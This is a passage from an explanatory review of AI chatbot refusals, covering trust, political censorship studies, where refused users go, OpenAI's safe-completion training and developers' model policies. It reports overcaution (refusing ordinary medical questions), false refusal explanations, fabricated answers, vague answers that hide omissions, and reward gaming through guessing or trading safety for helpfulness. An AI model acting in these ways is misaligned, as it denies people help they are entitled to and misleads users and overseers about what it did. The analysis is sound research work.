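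In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), chatbots changed people's trust in true and false headlines whether or not the chatbot shared the reader's politics. But for politically distant headlines, a chatbot with distant views raised trust less than a more moderate one did.

A chatbot can also lose trust by behaving unexpectedly. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that, in an exploratory analysis, people trusted AI less after a chatbot took a position that clashed with its supposed party, even though the conversations may have made them less polarised. A company that gives its chatbot a surprising opinion to seem neutral could therefore create new suspicion.

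### Is the suspicion justified?

Some AI systems do give different answers depending on whose politics are involved. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked 10 models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in 10 places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can freely criticise the authorities, such as Chile and the UK, and 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The requests came from Australia, where none of those restrictions apply.

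Grok 4 Fast never refused, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about the freer places and 59% of requests about the less free ones. The Board's figures for Google's and DeepSeek's models are harder to use because some differ between its text and its tables.

The models' explanations were sometimes false. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer criticising Turkey's president, explaining that it couldn't do this for any political figure in any country. Yet it made such flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles III every time the researchers asked. A user who noticed this would have good reason to doubt the next explanation. The Board warns that models can't reliably explain their own behaviour, so the false explanation doesn't prove that anyone meant to protect the Turkish president. It could be a pattern learned from the training data.

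Chinese models provide a clearer case. China requires AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content and checks their models before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions when asked in Chinese, while the others refused less than 3%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology wasn't the main cause. But the study compared existing models, so it can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

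The Chinese models also gave some completely inaccurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek was completely wrong 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. BaiChuan refused the most questions, at 60%, but was completely wrong only 8% of the time.

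Refusals are therefore a poor guide to whether a system's answers can be trusted. Someone who judged these two models by their refusals would have been more suspicious of BaiChuan, though DeepSeek gave false answers more often. Users can at least see that something is missing when a model refuses, but not when it invents a biography. Euronews (2026) quotes the researchers' concern that censorship may affect both what users can find out and whether they realise anything has been censored.

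Both studies measured how models behave, not whether users noticed or trusted them less. People's suspicions may have little to do with actual filtering. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, 17 of 20 Chinese interviewees strongly preferred Chinese AI tools to American ones, and one said a local AI was more trustworthy because it was "ours". Twenty people can't represent China, but if suspicion came from refusals on political questions, we would expect the opposite preference.

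### Can refusals cause the suspicion?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told people about the bias or the hidden instructions. A chatbot user has to infer them from the chatbot's behavior, and a refusal is one of the few visible signs.

Some users draw this conclusion. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago analysed more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in AI tools. People complained that the same request could succeed one day and fail the next, and that the explanations were too generic to tell them what had gone wrong. The researchers also read the policies of 14 tools and found that the rules were often scattered across terms of service, help pages and FAQs, so users who suspect unfair treatment have trouble checking.

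People who post on Reddit about moderation are more likely than most to be unhappy with it, so these complaints can't show how common the suspicion is. They are also about what the tools wouldn't do, and the researchers didn't test whether the users believed the tools' other answers. The best evidence on that question comes from the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which refusals didn't change how accurate people thought a chatbot's other answers were. But those were inability refusals, which give people little reason to suspect a hidden agenda.

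Policy refusals could plausibly make some people discount accurate warnings, but no experiment has tested this directly. Researchers could give one group several policy refusals, another several inability refusals and a third several ordinary answers, then give all three the same correct warning about codeine and wine. They would need to measure whether people heeded the warning, and ask separately whether people thought the system was withholding information.

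The effect would probably depend on what the chatbot refuses to discuss. A general caveat about bias had no detectable effect in the experiment with ChatGPT, so a refusal to mock the King of Thailand probably wouldn't make many people doubt advice about painkillers. Refusals to answer ordinary medical questions are more worrying. If a chatbot won't say whether paracetamol is safe after two beers, a user may decide that the company cares more about avoiding lawsuits than about giving her an honest answer. She would then have a reason to dismiss its warning about codeine as another attempt to avoid lawsuits.

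## Where do people go when an AI refuses?

After a refusal, most people send nothing more in that conversation, and most of those who continue repeat the request in some form. Nobody appears to have measured how many of those who stop then search the web, ask a person or open a different chatbot. The best clues come from cases where people lost access to a whole website or app. Many of them found a way to keep using it or moved to a well-known rival.

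The person with the headache can rephrase her question, give up, search the web, ask someone such as a pharmacist, or try a less restricted AI model. Rephrasing isn't displacement, because she stays with the same chatbot.

### What conversation logs show

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied refusals in two public collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025. The main analysis covered opening messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Models refused 22,242 of them, and users sent another message after 3,046 of those refusals. An AI model sorted these follow-up messages by what the user was doing.

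| What the user did next | Per 100 refused conversations |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 86 |
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 7 |
| Tried to pressure or trick the model into complying | 2 |
| Changed the subject | 1 |
| Complained without trying again | 1 |
| Sent a blank message or something else | 2 |

Many conversations end after one reply anyway, so the figure of 86 doesn't show how many ended because of the refusal. To find that out, Kireyev compared refusals and answers to near-identical prompts, which removes much of the difference between people who ask risky questions and people who don't. This comparison is possible because chatbots generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 began with the same request for an episode of a series based on the Disney film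 *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and answered once.

Kireyev made this comparison for 13 pairings of a model with a group of users. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect could have been zero. Weighting all 13 estimates by the number of refusals gives an average drop of about 6 points. By that rough estimate, about 80 of the 86 users who stopped would also have stopped after getting an answer.

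The adjustment made a big difference for some models. In a simple comparison, refusals appeared to cause a 21-point drop for Koala, an early open chatbot, but the adjusted drop was 3 points and could have been due to chance. A company that looked only at the simple comparison would blame refusals for losing people who were about to leave anyway.

The effect also depended on who was using the model. Refusals by the same version of GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample of only riskier prompts. For one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals seemed to raise the chance by 8 points, but the estimate was uncertain enough that they may have lowered it. Many of these users were persistent, so another message is weak evidence that someone was content. Across all the models, complaints made up 8% of non-blank messages after a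 refusal and 1% of those after an answer.

Researchers also can't tell from logs whether someone gave up or went elsewhere. The person with the headache would count as having stopped if she went to bed, phoned a pharmacist, started a new conversation or opened another chatbot. Kireyev warns that the two sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, who may be unusually persistent or quick to lose interest.

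The study measured what happened within a conversation, not whether people stopped using the chatbot altogether. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failed exchange. A developer would need to know how many of the failed exchanges led to a departure, which that figure doesn't show.

There is even less evidence on the remaining options. Some users turn to a person after a refusal. Tang and colleagues interviewed a man who eventually accepted that he needed professional help, but a handful of interviews can't show how common this is.

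### Most users already have a second chatbot

Trying another chatbot is easy for most users because they already use more than one. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026, weighting the results to match the population of AI users. In the month before the survey, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Google's Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Four in five had tried a second assistant at some point, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks.

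Fewer people used the assistants with a reputation for being less restricted. About 20% had used Grok in the past month, but only 2% used it as their main assistant. For DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models people can download, the figures were 10% and less than 1%. DeepSeek is also an imperfect example of an unrestricted assistant because its models refuse many questions about Chinese politics.

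The survey had no questions about refusals, so it can't show why anyone opened a second assistant. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) covered content policies in a smaller survey, *Beyond Benchmarks*, of 388 people recruited in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, at 3.69 out of 5. But only 26 people rated Grok, and only six had switched to it from another main assistant. Among 170 people who described their biggest frustration with AI, 15% complained of censorship, including over-refusal, and 22% complained of false answers.

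Refusals therefore seem to matter to a minority of keen users, some of whom may choose an assistant to avoid refusals. But the chatbot they switch to isn't necessarily less safe than the one they left. If ChatGPT refused the painkiller question and Gemini answered it correctly, the person would be better off for switching.

The same ease of switching weakens refusals of requests that really are dangerous. If two chatbots each refused 80% of such requests, and their refusals were independent, both would refuse only 64%. Models probably refuse many of the same requests, so the real figure would be higher, but trying a second chatbot can only improve a user's chances of getting an answer.

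### Strict models and open competitors

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to examine how refusals affect competition between models. Proprietary models, which companies keep on their own servers, gave better replies than open models, which anyone can download, but refused more often.

To analyse the votes, they built a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what people value from the options they pick. Such a model scores each option on its features, such as reply quality and the chance of a refusal, and assumes that people usually pick the highest-scoring option. Researchers find the weight for each feature that best explains real choices, then change a feature and calculate what people would choose instead. This model also covered the choice between sending a safe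 prompt and a risky one.

Kireyev and Vitorino concluded that strict moderation by proprietary developers allows lower-quality open models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation rules, the open models would lose this advantage, and the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary ones.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose people prefer the proprietary model's answer 70% of the time when both models answer. On risky prompts, the proprietary model refuses 40% of the time and the open model 10%, independently of each other. People always prefer an answer to a refusal, and they choose at random if both models refuse. The open model would then win 54% of the risky comparisons, even though people usually prefer the proprietary model's answers. If a new rule made each model refuse 40% of risky prompts, the open model's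 share would fall to 43%.

This kind of analysis can show that people would often accept a lower-quality answer instead of a refusal, but not how many would switch products. LMArena visitors see both replies side by side, without knowing which models wrote them, and choosing the open model takes no extra effort. A ChatGPT user who gets a refusal has to think of an alternative, open it and explain her problem again. She may also have a subscription or a long chat history she doesn't want to lose. The model's market shares are therefore better evidence of what people prefer than of which product they would use.

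The votes are also weak evidence of demand for harmful content, since some of the demand for less strict models is probably for things like rude jokes. In Pasch's data from the same site, most policy refusals were responses to prompts that a moderation tool hadn't flagged.

Open models have also improved a lot since that study. As of December 2026, the best ones are only some months behind the strongest proprietary models. The largest open models are too big for an ordinary home computer, but companies can run them and offer them through a website.

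Better open models make displacement less worrying for the painkiller question, since a model a few months behind the best could probably answer a question about codeine and alcohol. But they also mean a proprietary model's refusal of a dangerous request may prevent less harm than it once did.

### What people do when they lose a whole service

Governments and companies sometimes cut off a website or app suddenly, which lets researchers see where its users go. Losing a service is a bigger change than getting one refusal, so these cases probably exaggerate how hard people would work to get a single answer. But studies of them can track what people do outside the restricted service, which the chatbot logs don't show.

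Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and found more use there of tools for bypassing censorship, including virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among Italian users who belonged to an organisation, the chance of releasing new software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They suggest that developers spent the time finding a way back to ChatGPT. However, these users' total activity didn't clearly change, and users without an organisation showed no effect. The bypassing suggests that many people wanted ChatGPT itself back,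 so the study provides little evidence about whether they would accept a riskier substitute.

**Age checks on adult websites.** Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied the laws' effect by comparing Google search data from each state with a law to data from a weighted mix of other states.

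A later version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, reports that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main noncompliant site had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. These figures suggest a large shift to the noncompliant site, but they are percentage changes in search interest and don't show how many people moved or how much time they spent there.

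Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured time directly, using a panel of about 550,000 internet users who had agreed to have their browsing recorded. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites before the restrictions, they estimated this breakdown afterwards:

| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that had never restricted access | 50 |
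| Continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| Was no longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

The restrictions affected only about 50 of the 100 hours. Of those 50, about 30 stayed on the same sites, 10 moved to other sites and 10 stopped. Almost all of the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, two other famous sites, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to fringe sites outside the top 25.

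If refused chatbot users behave similarly, more of them will try another well-known assistant than look for an obscure model with no restrictions. But they will probably be less persistent. Only about 9 in 100 refused conversations in Kireyev's data continued with another attempt at the same request, while three fifths of viewing time continued on restricted sites. Viewing time also gives more weight to heavy users, who have the most reason to find a way back.

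The browsing study covers only adults and roughly the first two months after each restriction, and it leaves out private browsing, which many people presumably use for pornography. Brown and colleagues also couldn't see whether anyone was using a VPN, so they inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on restricted sites.

In late September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that by 30 September, four of China's 50 most popular free iPhone apps were VPNs. People could have downloaded VPNs earlier to reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, as the Open Technology Fund points out, but these Instagram users waited until they lost something they used every day.

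Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that the block gave many of these people access to more censored material than before. They had installed a VPN to see their friends' photographs, but it also opened sites the government had blocked for years. According to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, new users soon moved from pictures of pop stars to political content.

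A refusal could have a similar side effect. Someone who signs up to a less restricted chatbot for one answer about painkillers might then use it for later questions too, including ones on which it gives worse advice. But the refusal would have to matter enough for them to find and set up the alternative, and the Instagram users had lost far more than a single answer.

**Free access to uncensored news.** In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether people in China would read uncensored news if they could. Their experiment involved 1,800 university students in Beijing, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Some received a free tool for reaching blocked websites, but access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information.

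Some of the students with access were also temporarily encouraged to visit Western news sites, and they kept reading these sites after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge and beliefs also changed. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong.

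The students probably behaved differently from the Instagram users because the students had no habit of reading foreign news and didn't know what they were missing, while the Instagram users knew what they had lost. A chatbot user is somewhere in between, because she wants the answer enough to have asked for it but may never have had such an answer from this chatbot.

Displacement is therefore likely to be greater when a chatbot suddenly stops answering questions it used to answer than when it has always refused them, much as users reacted angrily when GPT-4o was removed. Chen and Yang's results also suggest that displacement may last, since a person who needs one push to try another source may keep using it after the refusals stop.

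### When does displacement outweigh the benefit of refusing?

A refusal can reduce harm even if some people go somewhere worse, as long as there aren't too many of them. Let *hA* be the expected harm if the AI answers, *hB* the expected harm if the person uses another source, and *h0* the expected harm if she gets no answer. If a share *s* of refused people go to the other source and the rest go without, the expected harm from refusing is:

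*s* × *hB* + (1 − *s*) × *h0*

Refusing lowers harm only if this is less than *hA*. When the other source is more harmful than no answer, the condition becomes:

*s* < (*hA* − *h0*) / (*hB* − *h0*)

For example, suppose that for every 1,000 people who ask a question, the AI's answer would harm 2, the other source would harm 6 and having no answer would harm 1. The limit is (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. If 10% of refused people go to the other source, refusing harms 1.5 people per 1,000 and is safer than answering. If 30% do, refusing harms 2.5 and answering is safer.

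| Harm per 1,000: AI's answer | Other source | No answer | When does refusing lower harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | If fewer than 20% go elsewhere |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | Always |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Never |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | If more than 50% go elsewhere |

In the second row, the ratio is 6 / 3, or 2. No more than 100% of people can go elsewhere, so refusing always lowers harm. Even if everyone found another source, they would do less damage with it. This could describe a dangerous request for which the AI would be unusually helpful.

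The third row covers a question where the AI's answer is safer than no answer. Someone who doesn't know that codeine and wine are dangerous together might take both if the chatbot won't discuss medicines. Refusing would then do harm even if nobody went elsewhere for an answer.

In the last row, the other source is the safest option, as a pharmacist might be. This reverses the inequality, so refusing lowers harm only if more than half of people ask the pharmacist. That seems unlikely late at night, when the pharmacy is shut.

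People don't all go to the same place, so *hB* has to be an average. Suppose half of those who leave in the first row find a pharmacist, whose advice harms 0.5 people per 1,000, and the other half use the original source. The average harm falls from 6 to 3.25 per 1,000, and the limit rises from 20% to 44%. A developer therefore needs to know both how many people leave and where they go.

Retrying lowers the limit. If a quarter of refused people eventually get the answer from the same chatbot, the refusal doesn't change their risk. It can protect only the other three quarters, so the limit in the first row falls to 15% of everyone who was refused.

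The formula counts only harm, not what people lose when they don't get a useful answer. For example, someone might spend the night with a headache that paracetamol would have cured. Including that loss would make refusing harder to justify, particularly for low-risk questions.

No available study gives a value of *s* for AI refusals. In Kireyev's data, 86 in 100 refused users sent nothing more, but it is unknown how many of them went elsewhere. In the study of adult websites, about a fifth of the affected time moved to other sites, but there is no reason to expect the same proportion for questions about medicine.

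A browsing panel like the one Brown and colleagues used could provide an estimate of where people go after a refusal. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their chatbot conversations along with their browsing data, find near-identical questions that a chatbot had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and compare which sites people visited in the next hour. The comparison is necessary because people also look things up after getting an answer.

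The harms would be harder to measure, because researchers would need more than 20,000 people in each group to reliably tell a risk of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000. It would be more practical to have doctors or pharmacists rate the advice people found after a refusal and compare it with what the chatbot would have said.

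## How should refusals and caveats be written?

A chatbot should refuse rarely, and when it does, it should tell the person what is missing and where to get it. Warnings should go next to the claims that need them. The evidence for this advice is uneven, because most studies measured how people rated a reply and few measured what people did next.

| Choice | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decline rarely | Strong for satisfaction, weak for safety | People rated every kind of refusal below an answer, but nobody has measured how much harm refusals cause or prevent |
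| Give a specific reason | Moderate | Reasons raised ratings in two experiments, though much less when people saw the same stock reasons twice |
| Don't guess at bad motives | Weak to moderate | Interviews and votes point this way, but no experiment has isolated the accusation |
| Offer a usable next step | Moderate for ratings, untested for outcomes | Redirection beat a flat refusal, but nobody had to follow it up |
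| Keep warnings for the claims that need them | Moderate, partly by analogy | Selective hedges helped people in a trivia game, and clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more of them |

A policy of rarely refusing is easiest to defend for harmless requests. For dangerous requests, the case for it depends partly on how many people would turn to a worse source if refused, which is unknown.

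A refusal or caveat should give a specific reason that the user can act on. If the assistant says "I don't know which painkiller you have", the user can check the packet, but "I can't give medical advice" leaves them with nothing to do. The next step also has to be possible at the time, such as calling a phone line that is open when the pharmacy is closed.

The advice about motives has some support from research on how people make excuses. Li and colleagues cite work showing that an excuse also assigns blame. People who plead inability take the blame themselves, those who cite a rule pass it to whoever made the rule, and those who give a moral reason put it on the person who asked. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of "blind refusal", in which models declined to help people get around a rule even when the rule was unjust or absurd. A chatbot that gives a moral reason for refusing in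 such a case blames someone who may have done nothing wrong.

### Safe completions

Guessing at users' motives is also unreliable, which is one reason OpenAI changed how it trains models to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 replied only that it couldn't help. At least one of these replies was a mistake.

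OpenAI had trained o3 to comply with acceptable requests and refuse the rest. Safe-completion training is instead based on whether the reply is safe. The difference matters most for dual-use requests, which could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

The training has two stages. In the first, the developers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and have a reasoning model consult it before writing a reply. Another model filters out unsafe replies. The developers then remove the policy text and train the new model on what is left, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. It learns to choose between three kinds of reply:

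- a full answer, when there is no real risk
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without details that someone could misuse
- a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, when even part of the answer would be unsafe

In the second stage, the model writes replies and gets a reward for each. One reward model scores safety (*s*) from 0 to 1, and another scores helpfulness (*h*) from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives and a clear reason for declining. With invented scores, the rewards for a risky request might look like this:

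| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous details | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and where to get the rest | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance plus some borderline details | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The flat refusal now scores almost nothing, so a model can raise its score by finding a better response. But the last row shows a possible weakness. Because the formula multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, a model can also raise its overall score by giving up a little safety for more helpfulness, unless the safety score falls steeply for borderline details.

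OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether the reply would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing. Users who ask how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. Stated motives still matter, so someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a polite refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

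### Did it work?

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training but differed from o3 in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on safety-related subjects, and an AI grader scored the replies.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious ones. Average helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale's design. It gave flat refusals the lowest score and concrete alternatives the second highest, so a model trained to offer alternatives was bound to score higher.

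The human evaluation is more convincing. Reviewers compared anonymous replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's reply more helpful in 30%.

The new models' mistakes were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. They could be examples of the trade-off in the last row of the table.

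All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and the reviewers weren't the users who had made the requests. Nobody recorded whether users noticed what a safe completion left out or where they went afterwards. The study gives good evidence that a model can be more helpful without becoming much less safe, but little evidence about reactance or displacement.

OpenAI used safe-completions in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, according to its *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. In its October Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave "refusal or safe completion" as the two options for instructions that a model shouldn't simply follow.

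Other researchers have since tried to get similar replies without retraining a model. They use steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) contrasts its method with the earlier SafeSteer, which moves the model away from refusing and towards safe content on the subject. *ALTSTEER* keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. Keeping the refusal helps users because they can tell that the model has declined something.

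### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also retired most of the detailed style guidance. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is a long document published in January 2026 that the company uses in training.

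**Preachiness.** The constitution treats it as a fault to lecture people who haven't asked for moral guidance, or to assume bad intent on little evidence. OpenAI frames the problem in terms of human agency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI policy commentary, quotes the company's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but the decision stays with the user. By that standard, it could mention that codeine and wine are dangerous together, but not withhold the answer because she ought to drink less.

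Askell and colleagues also count needless caveats as a failure of over-caution. OpenAI now relies on broader principles, such as being truthful about the model's uncertainty. That principle supports hedging a doubtful claim, but not putting the same disclaimer on every answer.

**Openness about declining.** Under Anthropic's unusually specific rule, Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should make clear that it isn't helping. It also shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is its best, which the constitution calls "deceptively sandbagging". Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers this a good rule for people too. OpenAI's definition of honesty covers what the model "does" as well as what it knows, which seems to rule out a silent omission. OpenAI also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits"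 in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The two companies therefore seem to agree on most of this, though Anthropic's instructions are more detailed. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character. He found the new Spec similar in practice to the old one, but objected that some of the deleted "style" guidance, such as an instruction to love humanity, was not about style.

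Written policies also describe only how a company wants its model to behave. Claude Opus 4.6 still gave an ethical reason for most of the refusals Li and colleagues collected. An ethical reason isn't necessarily a lecture, but the finding suggests a rule against moralising doesn't produce morally neutral refusals.

### Is a vague answer tactful or deceptive?

Anthropic's rule conflicts with partial compliance, the type of refusal people liked best in the research. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They recommend this approach and describe the result as an illusion of compliance.

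There is a reasonable case for vague replies. Zheng and colleagues point to research on politeness, in which people use them to avoid straining a relationship. Someone who answers an invitation with "I'll see how the week goes" has probably declined, and few people would call that a lie. A vague reply also avoids shaming anyone. Every sentence in it can be true, and a user who wants more detail can ask a follow-up question.

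The comparison with invitations fails in one important way, because the person who gave one knows the convention and can usually work out that the answer is no. A chatbot user has no such convention to go by, since most replies are complete answers. If she reads a general paragraph about alcohol and medicines, she may well conclude that there is nothing more specific to know. This misunderstanding isn't an accident, since the designers intended the reply to look cooperative.

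She might then take codeine with false confidence and not phone a pharmacist, because she doesn't know she still needs to. Zheng and colleagues argue that partial compliance acknowledges users' autonomy, but someone can't choose to look for information if she thinks she already has it.

Concealing an omission has one possible safety benefit. A user who doesn't notice it is less likely to look elsewhere, which helps if the other source is worse than no answer. But this works best on trusting people with harmless questions, because someone trying to do something dangerous needs the details and will notice they are missing.

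Users who discover a hidden omission could also lose more trust than they would after an open refusal, because they have reason to wonder which earlier answers were incomplete too. Nobody appears to have tested this with refusals. The nearest evidence is that a chatbot was less persuasive after people read its secret instructions. Hiding an attempt at persuasion is worse than leaving out a detail, so discovering an omission would probably have a smaller effect.

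A better version keeps the general information and adds a sentence about what is missing. Suppose a chatbot's rules forbid it to tell individuals which medicines to take. It could reply:

> "Codeine and other opioids can kill when combined with alcohol, so don't take those tonight. I can't tell you whether another painkiller is safe for you, because this service doesn't advise on individual cases. The leaflet in the packet covers alcohol, and a pharmacist or medical helpline can answer the question."

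GPT-5's reply to the firework request similarly names the details it won't provide, gives the reason in one sentence, and suggests consulting the manufacturer's data sheet and a licensed professional.

Admitting the omission would probably make the reply less popular. The reply would give the same content as partial compliance but admit to withholding something, as an explained refusal does, so its ratings might fall between the two. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same partial answer, with the admission in only one version. They should ask people how satisfied they are, whether they think the answer was complete, and what they would do next. If the version with the admission scores half a point lower on satisfaction but many more people realise that they need to ask a pharmacist, it is the better reply.

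### Why satisfaction is a poor target

A developer who trained a model to maximise satisfaction would have no reason to make that trade. The ratings collected by Nahar and colleagues show how badly this could go. Even the best-rated group of refusals averaged 1.91 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 2.97 for false answers and 0.81 more than that for true ones. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected satisfaction from guessing is:

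2.97 + 0.81 × *p*

This is higher than 1.91 even when *p* is zero. A model trained on these ratings would learn never to respond "I don't know", including when its answer would certainly be wrong.

Ordinary accuracy tests encourage the same habit, as Nahar and colleagues note. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal always rewards guessing. Developers can fix this by penalising errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and declining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, which might suit a question about codeine, the threshold is 99%. Users' ratings contain no such penalty, because people usually rate an answer before they find out whether it was wrong.

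Satisfaction is also a bad guide to which requests to refuse, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with a bad motive. Rewarding satisfaction would favour hidden omissions over disclosed ones. A model could therefore raise its ratings by guessing, helping people do harm or concealing what it had left out.

OpenAI's formula deals with harmful requests, because a safety score of zero cancels any amount of helpfulness. It deals less clearly with concealment, because a transparent refusal counts towards indirect helpfulness, but a response can meet the definition of a safe completion without disclosing what was omitted.

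Ratings are still useful for comparing two replies that contain the same information and are equally open about what is missing. If people much prefer one, there is little reason to use the other.

### When a reason does harm or isn't true

Explaining a refusal in detail can help someone get around it. If a chatbot says it refused because a request mentioned quantities, someone with bad intentions can remove the quantities and try again. This is a good argument for the part of Anthropic's policy that lets Claude withhold its reasons, but a weaker one for hiding the refusal itself, since "I won't help with that part" reveals little.

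A refusal can limit the risk by naming only what the user has already mentioned. GPT-5 listed battery types, wire lengths and other details that it wouldn't provide for the firework, but all of them were in the user's request. An innocent user could see from the list exactly what to look up, without the list giving a dangerous user any new information.

The reason may also be false, like Claude Sonnet 4's claim that it couldn't make a flyer criticising any political figure. Models can also misstate whether they are refusing. Li and colleagues had to classify replies by their content because some began with a refusal and then gave the answer, while others did the opposite. Xue and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can teach a model to associate certain words with refusing. If so, a model may refuse because of the words "drinking" and "pills" and then give a plausible reason about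 medical history.

Sometimes a reason for refusing is available, but the user isn't given it. In the firework example, o3's written reasoning referred to a policy against helping with explosives, but its reply was only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A short version of that reasoning would have been more informative, though not necessarily the whole truth, since a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what caused its answer.

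Developers have more control over reasons that come from the surrounding software. If a safety filter blocked the reply, they can have the app display that reason. When the cause is uncertain, it is safer to state plainly what is missing than to explain why. Users can check "I haven't included a dose" by reading the reply, but they can't check a stated motive such as "I'm declining because I care about your safety."

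### A better answer about painkillers

The chatbot doesn't need to refuse the person with the headache. The left-hand column, read top to bottom, is a complete reply.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
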